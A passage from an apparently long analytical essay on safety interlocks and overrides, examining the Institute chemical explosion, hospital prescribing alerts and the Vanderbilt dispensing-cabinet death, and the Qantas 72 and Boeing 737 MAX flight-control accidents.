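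After 72 hours the plant must either restore the function or formally accept running without it for a while. If it accepts that, it must revise its procedures and tell the people who use them. Without this step, a bypass can become a constraint change that nobody has announced. The drawings still show a working function, so reviewers will assume it works at the next hazard review. New operators will learn from a manual that describes a trip the plant no longer has.

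The Chevron standard doesn't specify when the 72 hours begin. They should run from the first time the crew applies the bypass. Otherwise, someone could restart the 72-hour period by restoring the function for a minute every third day.

### The explosion at Institute

Bayer CropScience made the pesticide ingredient methomyl at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes an explosion there on 28 August 2008, when the methomyl unit was restarting with a new computer control system.

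Waste from the process went into a tank called the residue treater, which broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent. The operators had to partly fill the tank with clean solvent and heat it to 135 °C before adding any waste, so that the methomyl would break down as fast as it arrived. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, and if it built up in a cold tank, it could later decompose all at once. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the tank was hot enough and the liquid was circulating.

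The heater had never worked well enough. Operators told the investigators that it could reach only about 130 °C, so the temperature interlock blocked the feed during start-ups. Some of them had got used to bypassing the interlock and opening the valve by hand when the tank was 5 to 10 degrees below the required temperature. The decomposing methomyl then supplied the remaining heat. Because this had worked before, they probably came to see the interlock as an obstacle.

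On the night of the restart, the tank was nearly empty and nobody had heated it. The operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. At about 4 a.m. an operator opened the valve. Faults earlier in the process had raised the methomyl in the waste to as much as 40%, nearly twice the normal level. The pressure relief system could handle a concentration of only 1% inside the tank.

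More than 18 hours later, the pressure began to rise quickly. The operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to check. The tank exploded as they approached, and both died, one 41 days later. Eight others reported symptoms of chemical exposure or received treatment for it, and officials told about 40,000 people to stay indoors. The investigators called the two bypassed interlocks the most important layer of protection against this build-up of methomyl.

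The operators also bypassed a correct block elsewhere in the unit. Centrifuges were supposed to separate methomyl crystals from the liquid, but a high-level trip kept stopping them because the liquid level was too high. A faulty relay also stopped them whenever two ran together, and the staff thought the problems were linked. They bypassed the trip and ran the centrifuges by hand. The level was high because the methomyl had stayed dissolved, and this dissolved methomyl later filled the residue treater. As in the example of the rescue crew, the unwarranted stops from the relay had made it harder to recognise that the trip was correct.

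### Who knew and who approved

Under the rules at the Institute plant, bypassing a safety interlock required engineering approval and a password that control-room operators didn't have. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that supervisors commonly left their accounts logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safety systems during start-up. In effect, this gave anyone at the screen general permission in advance, so no one had to consider whether a particular bypass was safe at the time.

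The staff admitted skipping the trial run with clean solvent, but they could not say who made the most important decision, which was to feed methomyl into an empty, unheated tank.

It is less clear how far up the company people knew. The full report concludes that management was too far removed from the work to know that some operators bypassed critical interlocks. But the Board's news release, quoted in *CSB report on Bayer CropScience* (2011), describes the interlock as bypassed "as had been done in previous operations with managers' knowledge". The two statements might be compatible if "managers" in the release includes supervisors. The evidence about the open accounts is good reason to think that supervisors knew about bypassing in general, but it doesn't establish that anyone above them knew about this interlock.

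The team that reviewed the unit's hazards in 2005 noticed that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system, but recommended nothing to stop them. It also assumed that the interlocks were active whenever the unit ran, so it concluded that the tank needed no more protection against a runaway reaction. By then operators may have been bypassing the temperature interlock for years, in which case the team's assumption was already false. Management of change is meant to prevent this kind of unannounced change to a safety constraint.

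After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had recommended revising the procedures for bypassing interlocks to cover temporary bypasses, such as those at start-up.

Bayer had also replaced shift supervision with self-directed teams, and the night shift had no technical adviser on duty. A supervisor or adviser might have objected when the team itself decided to start the unit before the equipment was ready. IEC 61511 requires companies to identify staffing changes that affect the protective system. Draft refinery rules in *Process Safety Comparison* (2018), from Washington state's labour department (L&I), also count some alterations to a company's organisation as changes. This is sensible because a rule that requires a supervisor's approval offers little protection on a shift without a supervisor.

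The bypass at Institute lasted less than a day, so it would not have exceeded Chevron's 72-hour limit. Chevron's other rules would have been more useful, because a permit would have recorded who made the decision and a risk assessment should have revealed that the tank was cold. But Institute had rules too, and a written standard is not evidence that a plant's staff follow it.

### What a bypass log can record

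A log is most useful at a change of shift, when the people who know about a bypass go home. Operators at Institute kept an electronic log, but nobody recorded that the clean solvent and the heating had been left out. The night shift also didn't mention that it had started filling the tank. A day-shift worker therefore believed the tank was empty and didn't take the sample that was due. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the accident most likely would not have happened with proper written and spoken handovers.

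The investigators don't report whether anyone logged the bypasses. The new control system displayed the status of every safety interlock in colour on the operators' console, but this was little help when the people looking at the display had set the bypass or had grown used to seeing it.

People outside the control room also need to know when protection is off. The unit's detector for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, was out of service that night because of a fault. Bayer's emergency staff didn't know this, and took the lack of an alarm as a sign that no gas had escaped.

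A log that people fill in by hand will miss the bypasses they would rather not report. The control system could record each bypass automatically, but at Institute it might have recorded the supervisor's name for one that an operator had set from the supervisor's open account. Plants can also check the equipment against the paperwork. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* calls for periodic inspections to find unexpected modifications, and for control over who can access the software's functions.

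A complete log doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In 2006 Bayer introduced software to track the safety problems found in its audits and hazard reviews. It automatically notified the people responsible, and a manager had to approve each item before it could be closed. When the tank exploded, some items from a 2007 audit were more than nine months overdue, including one to revise the unit's operating procedures. These items were audit actions, but a list of overdue bypasses would also depend on managers to act on it.

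Reviewers also have to read the entries together. Repeated bypasses of the temperature interlock at start-up suggest that the heater needs replacing, but a single one looks like a minor adjustment. The methomyl unit ran for only a few months at a time, with long breaks in between, so six months of entries might have covered just one start-up.

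## Medication warnings in hospitals and the trial of a near-absolute block

Hospital prescribing software checks each drug order against safety rules, and warns the prescriber or blocks the order if it breaks one. Doctors and nurses encounter these warnings and blocks often enough for researchers to count the overrides. In one randomised trial, researchers also tested the effect of making overrides harder to get.

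### How the software checks an order

Suppose a hospital doctor orders an antibiotic. The ordering software looks up the patient's other drugs, known allergies and recent test results, and checks the order against its rules. One rule might forbid a certain pair of drugs, and another might lower the maximum dose for patients with weak kidneys. If the order breaks a rule, a pop-up describes the problem and may suggest a safer drug.

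The doctor can usually close the warning window and continue with the order. A "hard stop" holds the order until the doctor takes a further step, usually phoning the pharmacy. This kind of hard stop is still a soft constraint in the sense used here, because people in the hospital can lift it.

Prescribing software warns about an action that a human has chosen, whereas an autonomous system chooses the action itself. Arkin's robot, for example, selects a shot, which two people may release. A doctor who overrides an alert is keeping to a decision they have already made, often with knowledge of the patient that the software lacks. Doctors may therefore override more readily than someone reviewing a machine's plan would, so hospital override rates are only a rough guide to other systems.

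### What a high override rate means

Clinicians in many hospitals override most medication alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates can exceed 90%. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites earlier research that found override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%.

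Such rates could mean that clinicians are careless or that the alerts are poor. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two experienced pharmacists checked 647 alerts, most of them classed as high severity, and judged 17.3% to be wrong in content. Of these 112 faulty alerts, 28 warned about combining drugs that can raise a patient's potassium with products that contain very little potassium. If the same share were faulty in a hospital where clinicians overrode 90% of alerts, at least 73 of every 100 alerts would be correct but overridden.

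But an alert can be correct in general and still be unhelpful for a particular patient. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years, or may already have arranged extra blood tests. A reviewer therefore has to read the patient's records to judge whether the doctor had a good reason to override the alert. Studies that review records in this way find both appropriate and inappropriate overrides, in proportions that depend largely on the type of alert.

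Override patterns can also indicate whether clinicians are considering the alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers, which appeared only for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, 60% if the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% if not. The rate was also lower for the patients who break the drugs down most slowly (30%) than for the intermediate group (39%). The clinicians were evidently not dismissing every alert by reflex. It is less clear whether their decisions were right, because having taken a drug before doesn't make it safe.

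Inappropriate overrides are often blamed on alert fatigue, in which people who see many unhelpful warnings stop paying attention to the important ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* describes how overriding can become a habit in this way. But researchers rarely define alert fatigue in measurable terms. A sustained fall in appropriate responses would be better evidence of it than a high override rate, because a hospital with poor alerts could have a high rate from the first day.

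### A trial of a near-hard stop

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published the randomised trial in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom and Schinnar explain in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011) that the university's hospital already had pharmacists phone clinicians who prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians continued to do so.

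The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either a new computer alert or the existing phone calls. They analysed 1,971 of them, nearly all resident physicians. In the control group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but didn't show it.

The alert told clinicians that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians who urgently needed it had to contact the pharmacy. The software also accepted the order if the clinician entered one particular reason, preventing a type of pneumonia. Clinicians used this second route only seven times, perhaps because the alert didn't mention it.

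The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not, within ten minutes, reorder the drug that had triggered the alert. HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a trade-press report on the trial, gives a breakdown of the orders.

| | New alert | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians analysed | 985 | 986 |
| Prescriptions for either drug | 4,203 | 4,623 |
| Alerts shown, or that would have appeared | 194 | 148 |
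| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Drug not reordered | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The odds ratio for reordering was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33) after adjustment for clinician type and repeated alerts to the same clinician. Strom and Schinnar describe this as making clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The share of alerts followed by a reorder fell by about half, which is still a large effect for a pop-up window.

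The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end. This suggests that clinicians can get used to even a strong block.

### Why the trial stopped early

The trial's ethics board at first doubted whether it was fair to deny the alert to the control group, because the board was so sure the alert would help. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month.

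These checks found four patients in the alert group who received their drug late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, after about six months of a planned seven.

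The four patients were about 8% of the 52 whose orders triggered the alert, though they were few among thousands of prescriptions. A phone call could have put each of their orders through, so an override can exist and still fail to help the patient in time.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It described an exception for clinicians whose patients urgently needed the antibiotic, but told anyone ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first. It gave no instructions for patients who needed both drugs. Warfarin accounted for two of the four delays and for 78 of the 83 reorders in the alert group.

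Before the new alert, a pharmacist phoned the doctor about a risky order. The alert instead stopped the order and required the doctor to phone the pharmacy, so a busy doctor could leave the matter unresolved. A safer design would block the order and also alert a pharmacist, so that someone other than the doctor was responsible for following up.

In terms of the drone inequality, making a block harder to override reduces b, the share of correct blocks that people lift, but it can also reduce a, the share of wrong blocks they lift. The trial did not measure the two separately, because it counted a reorder as a failure even if the patient needed both drugs. It also didn't establish how many bleeds the alert prevented. Strom and Schinnar accept that the benefits may or may not have outweighed the harms. The trial is good evidence that a near-absolute block changes what doctors order, but not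 that it leaves patients better off.

### Fewer alerts and graded severity

Hospitals have also tried to make clinicians pay more attention by showing fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support* describes, again second-hand, a large academic hospital whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with narrower criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept those that remained.

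Another approach is to grade alerts by severity and block only the most serious orders. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often each of three levels stopped a prescription at one specialist hospital:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
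| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of alerts and changed almost nothing, so the hospital could probably remove most of them without losing much. The researchers still recommend keeping reminders for low-risk problems, to avoid interrupting clinicians' work. They would reserve the mandatory level for contraindications, which are drugs that a particular patient should not have.

The grades probably don't explain the whole difference. If more serious problems receive higher grades, clinicians might have changed more of those orders anyway. A high rate of stopped prescriptions also doesn't show how many of those patients needed the drug, and Strom's trial ended because some patients did need it.

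### Whether reasons are informative

Some software makes clinicians give a reason before they can override an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared, and had to pick a reason from a menu each time they did.

In 650 of the 742 overrides, the doctor chose a promise to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient later. These answers are plausible, but they are also what a doctor in a hurry would pick. An auditor can learn little from them without checking whether the doctor kept the promise.

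The 98 comments that doctors typed were more useful. Some wrote that another doctor was responsible for the treatment, or that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug. Others disagreed with the recommendation or complained that the alert disrupted their work. The hospital could act on these comments, for example by sending the alert to the right doctor or hiding it for patients who had already tried the drug. Typed reasons therefore help identify what is wrong with an alert, but they are weaker evidence that an override was right, since the doctor who overrode the alert also wrote the explanation.

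Entering a reason can also override a block, as it did in Strom's trial when clinicians cited the pneumonia exception. This is quick, but the software cannot check whether the reason is true.

### The death at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from bleeding in her brain at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was due to have a scan on 26 December, and a doctor ordered a sedative, Versed, because she was claustrophobic. The nurse who went to fetch it, RaDonda Vaught, instead took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

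The drugs were in an automated dispensing cabinet, a computerised cupboard that normally releases a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. In an emergency, an override lets nurses take some drugs before that review. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a federal inspection report, records that the order for Versed reached the system at 2:47 p.m., a pharmacist approved it at 2:49, and Vaught took out the vecuronium at 2:59.

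Vaught told the inspectors that she had looked for Versed under the patient's name and couldn't find it. She switched to the override, typed "VE" while talking to a trainee, and chose the first drug on the list. The cabinet's default search used generic names, so it found vecuronium but not Versed, whose generic name is midazolam. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial without checking the name on the front.

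She then injected the drug and left. ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*, which reproduces parts of the inspection report, includes a technician's guess that Murphey was alone for about 30 minutes. Staff could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture wasn't sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. She died early the next morning.

A pharmacist had already approved the right drug, so Vaught didn't need an exception to the rules. The override gave her access to a much larger list of drugs when she only needed to find one. If the override had released only the drug the doctor had ordered, typing two letters could not have led her to vecuronium.

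### What the warnings said

The inspection report describes a red box on the cabinet's screen stating that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Prosecutors claimed there were more warnings. Their documents state that Vaught overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups about a paralysing drug, according to NPR's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry*. She also failed to notice that she was mixing a powder, although Versed is a liquid.

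The red box warned only about the use of the override, not the drug. Vaught testified that nurses used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids, and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. If so, nurses must have seen the same box before many harmless actions, so it gave them almost no information about the danger of this one. A more useful message would have compared the two drugs: "Ordered: midazolam, a sedative. Selected: vecuronium, which stops breathing."

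Alert fatigue is a weaker excuse for Vaught's missing the specific, correct warning on the cap in her hand. She admitted that she had been complacent and distracted.

### How routine overrides were

Vaught also said the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around delays while it upgraded its records system. Other testimony supports part of this. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that a former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, said all the hospital's nurses had faced delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to overcome them. The hospital's medication safety officer also testified that the cabinets had technical problems, according to the University of Florida (2022).

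Frequent overrides are also common with dispensing cabinets. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on these cabinets, lists queues, poor training and confusion about which overrides are allowed among the causes. As at the Institute plant, staff had a practical reason to bypass the constraint, and they kept doing so out of habit even when it was protecting someone.

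### What the hospital changed

In March 2018, Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the list of drugs that nurses could obtain by override. It kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because it judged that delays in an emergency would be more dangerous than the risk of a mix-up. This is a reasonable compromise if rocuronium is enough for emergencies, but a nurse could still use an override to take out a paralysing drug by mistake.

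The hospital reduced that risk in November by changing the search. Nurses now had to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find any of these drugs, and the hospital posted signs on the cabinets explaining this. It also revised its rules on giving drugs and monitoring patients, and barred clinical staff from starting a shift after 3 December until they had completed training on the changes and a test. The test makes this a stronger form of notice than the signature in Arkin's design, but it came almost a year after the death.

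Manufacturers also changed their cabinets so that nurses might have to type up to five letters during an override. Michael Cohen of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices told NPR that not all hospitals had adopted this. Two years after Murphey's death, the institute recorded a similar case in which a nurse used an override and confused Versed with verapamil, which also begins with "ve", but the patient survived.

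### How blame was divided

Vanderbilt fired Vaught and reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death publicly. According to KFF Health News, the hospital did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes. An anonymous tip revealed the error months later.

The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, then announced it would remove Vanderbilt from the programme. It withdrew that notice in December 2018, after accepting the hospital's plan of correction. State health officials concluded that the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility" but did not discipline it, because one of their lawyers said they could do so only for gross negligence.

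The state revoked Vaught's licence, reversing an earlier decision to take no action. Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide and made the override central to their case. In March 2022, a jury acquitted her of that charge but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, as Patient Safety Solutions reports. She received three years' probation, according to Taylor (2023) in *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*.

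ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, argues in *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* that the prosecution ignored failures in the hospital's systems and that the defence did not fully explain them to the jury. For example, staff could access a paralysing drug after typing two letters, and they couldn't search for brand and generic names at the same time.

Vaught was responsible for not reading the label and for leaving the patient unwatched. But she had no control over the cabinet's search or the list of drugs available by override, and the hospital could have changed both before anyone died. The cabinet's log recorded which nurse used the override at 2:59 p.m., but not whether the hospital had told her to work that way. Vanderbilt has never confirmed or denied that it relied on overrides to get around the delays.

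## Flight limits in airliners and the 737 MAX function pilots were not told about

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore limit a command that would stall the aircraft, overload its structure or roll it too far. Engineers call this flight envelope protection, after the "envelope" of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely.

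Much of this protection depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In 2008, false readings of this angle led to an accident on an Airbus when a protection forced the nose down. False readings also led to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a function unknown to most pilots forced the nose down.

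### Hard limits at Airbus and soft limits at Boeing

An Airbus usually flies in "normal law", a mode in which the computers limit its angle of attack, load, pitch, bank and speed. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the 2008 accident, certain faults switch the computers to "alternate law", which has fewer protections. Further faults lead to "direct law", which has none. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* adds that the crew can't select direct law. In normal operation the limits are therefore hard constraints, which pilots can't override by pulling harder on the stick.

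Boeing's flight limits are soft, meaning that pilots can override them. As a Boeing 777 rolls towards its bank limit, the control wheel becomes much harder to turn. This warns the pilot, who can still exceed the limit by applying enough force. The design follows from Boeing's stated philosophy that the pilot is the final authority over the aircraft.

The main argument for hard limits is that a startled pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get the strongest manoeuvre the aircraft can safely make. Airbus (2023) reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% in the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. These generations differ from older ones in other ways, so the protection may not account for the whole fall. Airbus also includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, so the figure isn't evidence that hard limits are safer than soft ones.

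Some pilots want to be able to exceed the limit of 2.5 g, or two and a half times the force of gravity. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, accepted that more than 3.8 g might damage the aircraft but argued that hitting a mountain would damage it more (Aviation Today, 1999). Pilots who agreed with him cited a China Airlines Boeing 747SP whose crew pulled well over 2.5 g to recover from a dive in 1985. The recovery is good evidence that an airframe can survive such loads, but weaker evidence against hard limits in general, because the 747SP had no such protection and a limit on its bank angle might have prevented the dive.

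The two sides mostly disagree about whether a pilot with a few seconds to decide can tell when the limit is wrong. The limit may also be wrong because the computers have bad data, which a pilot can sometimes recognise but the computers cannot.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. It had three units that measured speed, altitude and angle of attack. One of them began to send false values in short bursts, and two minutes later the aircraft suddenly pitched down.

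The flight computers had a safeguard against false readings. It worked in three steps:

1. The computers normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2.
2. If either angle differed too much from the middle value of all three units, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took one fresh average without comparing the units again.

The computers would have ignored a unit for the rest of the flight if it had stayed wrong for more than a second, but these bursts were shorter. One burst started the 1.2-second wait, and another happened to be present when the wait ended. Unit 1 was sending 50.6° and unit 2 the true value of about 2.3°, so the computers used an average of about 26°. At that angle the aircraft would have been stalling. Two functions responded, one moving the elevators (the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up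 and down) by 4° and the other by 6°.

The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but for about 1.8 seconds this had no effect. The dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less sharply, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

A limit that pilots could override with extra force might have let the captain end each dive sooner. It probably wouldn't have prevented most of the injuries, because the first jolt came before any pilot could have reacted.

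The only action the ATSB identified that could have prevented the first dive was switching off the air-data half of unit 1. This would have removed the false data without disabling the protection. The crew had no reason to do it. They were receiving false stall and overspeed warnings and a fault message about the other half of the unit, but no message linked these to the flight controls.

Eight days later, Airbus sent airlines a new procedure requiring crews to switch off both halves of the unit if that fault message appeared. In December another Qantas A330 developed the same fault. Its crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft didn't dive. Airbus also redesigned the software later, although the original had failed in this way only once in more than 28 million flight hours.

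The notice worked well because it gave pilots one recognisable message and a short, specific response. Boeing's notice to 737 MAX pilots ten years later was much harder to use.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, these engines produce lift, which makes the nose rise more easily than on earlier 737s. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high.

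MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

An envelope limit blocks or caps the pilot's commands, whereas MCAS took an action of its own. A pilot who wanted to prevent that action needed a stop override, not a release override. MCAS operated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

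Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. The first version worked only at high speed, started only when both the angle of attack and the g-load were high, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6°. In 2016, flight tests showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where a larger movement is needed for the same effect, and raised the limit there to 2.5°. It also dropped the g-load condition, so a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now set off a movement about four times as large as the original limit.

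Pilots had three ways to counter it:

- **The control column.** Pulling back raised the nose. On earlier 737s this also stopped the automatic trim from pushing the other way, but it did not stop MCAS.
- **The trim switches under the pilot's thumb.** These stopped MCAS and could reverse its movement. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches.
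- **The cutout switches.** These turned off all electric trim, after which the pilots had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

The thumb switches were therefore an override that lasted for one movement, and the cutout switches were a bypass. To stop MCAS for good, pilots had to use the cutout switches, which also disabled the motor that would have helped them undo what MCAS had already done.

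### How MCAS stayed out of the manuals

Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. Airlines wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing trim function. They had noted that presenting it as a new function might mean more certification work and more training.

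The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Some of its flight-test staff also learned that the function had been extended to low speeds, but the group that decided on pilot training did not. The safety assessment Boeing submitted still gave the limit as 0.6°.

In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the training group to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated far outside the normal range of flight, and the group agreed. That November he told a colleague that he had found it running at low speed in a simulator, and so had unknowingly lied to the regulators. He didn't correct the account, and in January 2017 he reminded the FAA to leave MCAS out.

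The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) records that the FAA certified the first MAX on 8 March 2017. Pilots who already flew the previous model took a short computer course that didn't mention MCAS. Arkin's advisor would have shown each pilot any rule added since their training.

Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, but the manuals had still left out the function.

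### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° too high. On its next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew, with a third pilot riding in the cockpit, eventually stopped it with the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta by hand. In the maintenance log, the captain reported speed and altitude faults but didn't mention the switches or the stall warning that had shaken his control column throughout the flight. The next crew therefore had no record of how MCAS had been stopped.

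The aircraft took off again the next morning as Flight 610. The captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft left the ground. Alerts showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. An alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors should also have appeared, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional display. Boeing had known of the error since 2017 but had not told airlines.

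When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS activated. The captain reversed its trim inputs with his thumb switches more than 20 times while the first officer searched the handbook for a checklist that fitted. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods. The stabiliser moved further nose-down, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

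The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, they treated Boeing as the catalyst but concluded that the disaster would not have happened without the other factors. Euronews (2019) summarises the nine factors as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

### The directive between the crashes

Boeing issued a bulletin about the fault on 6 November 2018, according to AINonline's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018). The next day, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) ordered airlines to revise the flight manual within three days.

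The directive warned that one false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and that the aircraft might then hit the ground. The new manual text told pilots to follow the existing "runaway stabilizer" procedure and to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. It also noted that the stabiliser could move in increments of up to 10 seconds.

The directive did not mention MCAS by name. Its closest reference was a note that a computer commanded pitch trim "to improve longitudinal handling characteristics". Pilots could not learn from it that the function worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, or that it would restart after they countered it with the thumb switches. The directive required no training. Boeing described MCAS by name in a message to airlines on 10 November.

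The signs pilots had to recognise were also less distinctive than the single fault message in the Airbus procedure. The directive listed nine possible indications, "some or all" of which might accompany the trim movement. Several of them, such as conflicting airspeed readings or a shaking control column, could just as easily lead a crew to a different checklist.

The directive's advice on the order of actions was too weak. It said that pilots "can" use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before switching the trim off, but did not warn that if they did not, the hand wheel might be too stiff to turn at high speed.

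In a December 2018 analysis, the FAA estimated that without a software fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 followed the directive correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa and soon showed about 75°. The captain's control column shook, and his speed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down twice.

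The first officer then called for the cutout switches, as the directive required, and MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser. But the crew had only partly reversed the earlier movements, and the engines were still at take-off power. As the aircraft accelerated past its maximum speed, the air loads on the tail grew. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it wasn't working.

More than two minutes later, the pilots apparently turned the electric trim back on and used it briefly to raise the nose. MCAS operated again five seconds later. Six minutes after take-off, the aircraft dived into a field, killing all 157 people on board.

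### Was the existing procedure enough?

Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know about MCAS, because a failure would look like any other runaway stabiliser. Every 737 pilot memorises the response to a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. The argument has some sense, because an airliner can fail in more ways than anyone can learn, and manuals often group failures by what the pilot sees instead of by cause. The crew on the flight before Lion Air 610 had also shown that the cutout switches worked.

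The accidents are strong evidence against it, however. In a typical runaway the stabiliser moves continuously, but MCAS moved it, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and then started again. Meanwhile, other alarms indicated faulty speed readings. The Lion Air captain repeatedly and successfully countered the movement without recognising it as a runaway.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by roughly 0.27° a second, so a pilot who responded in four seconds would have to undo about 1.1°, while one who took 10 seconds would have to undo the full 2.5°. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

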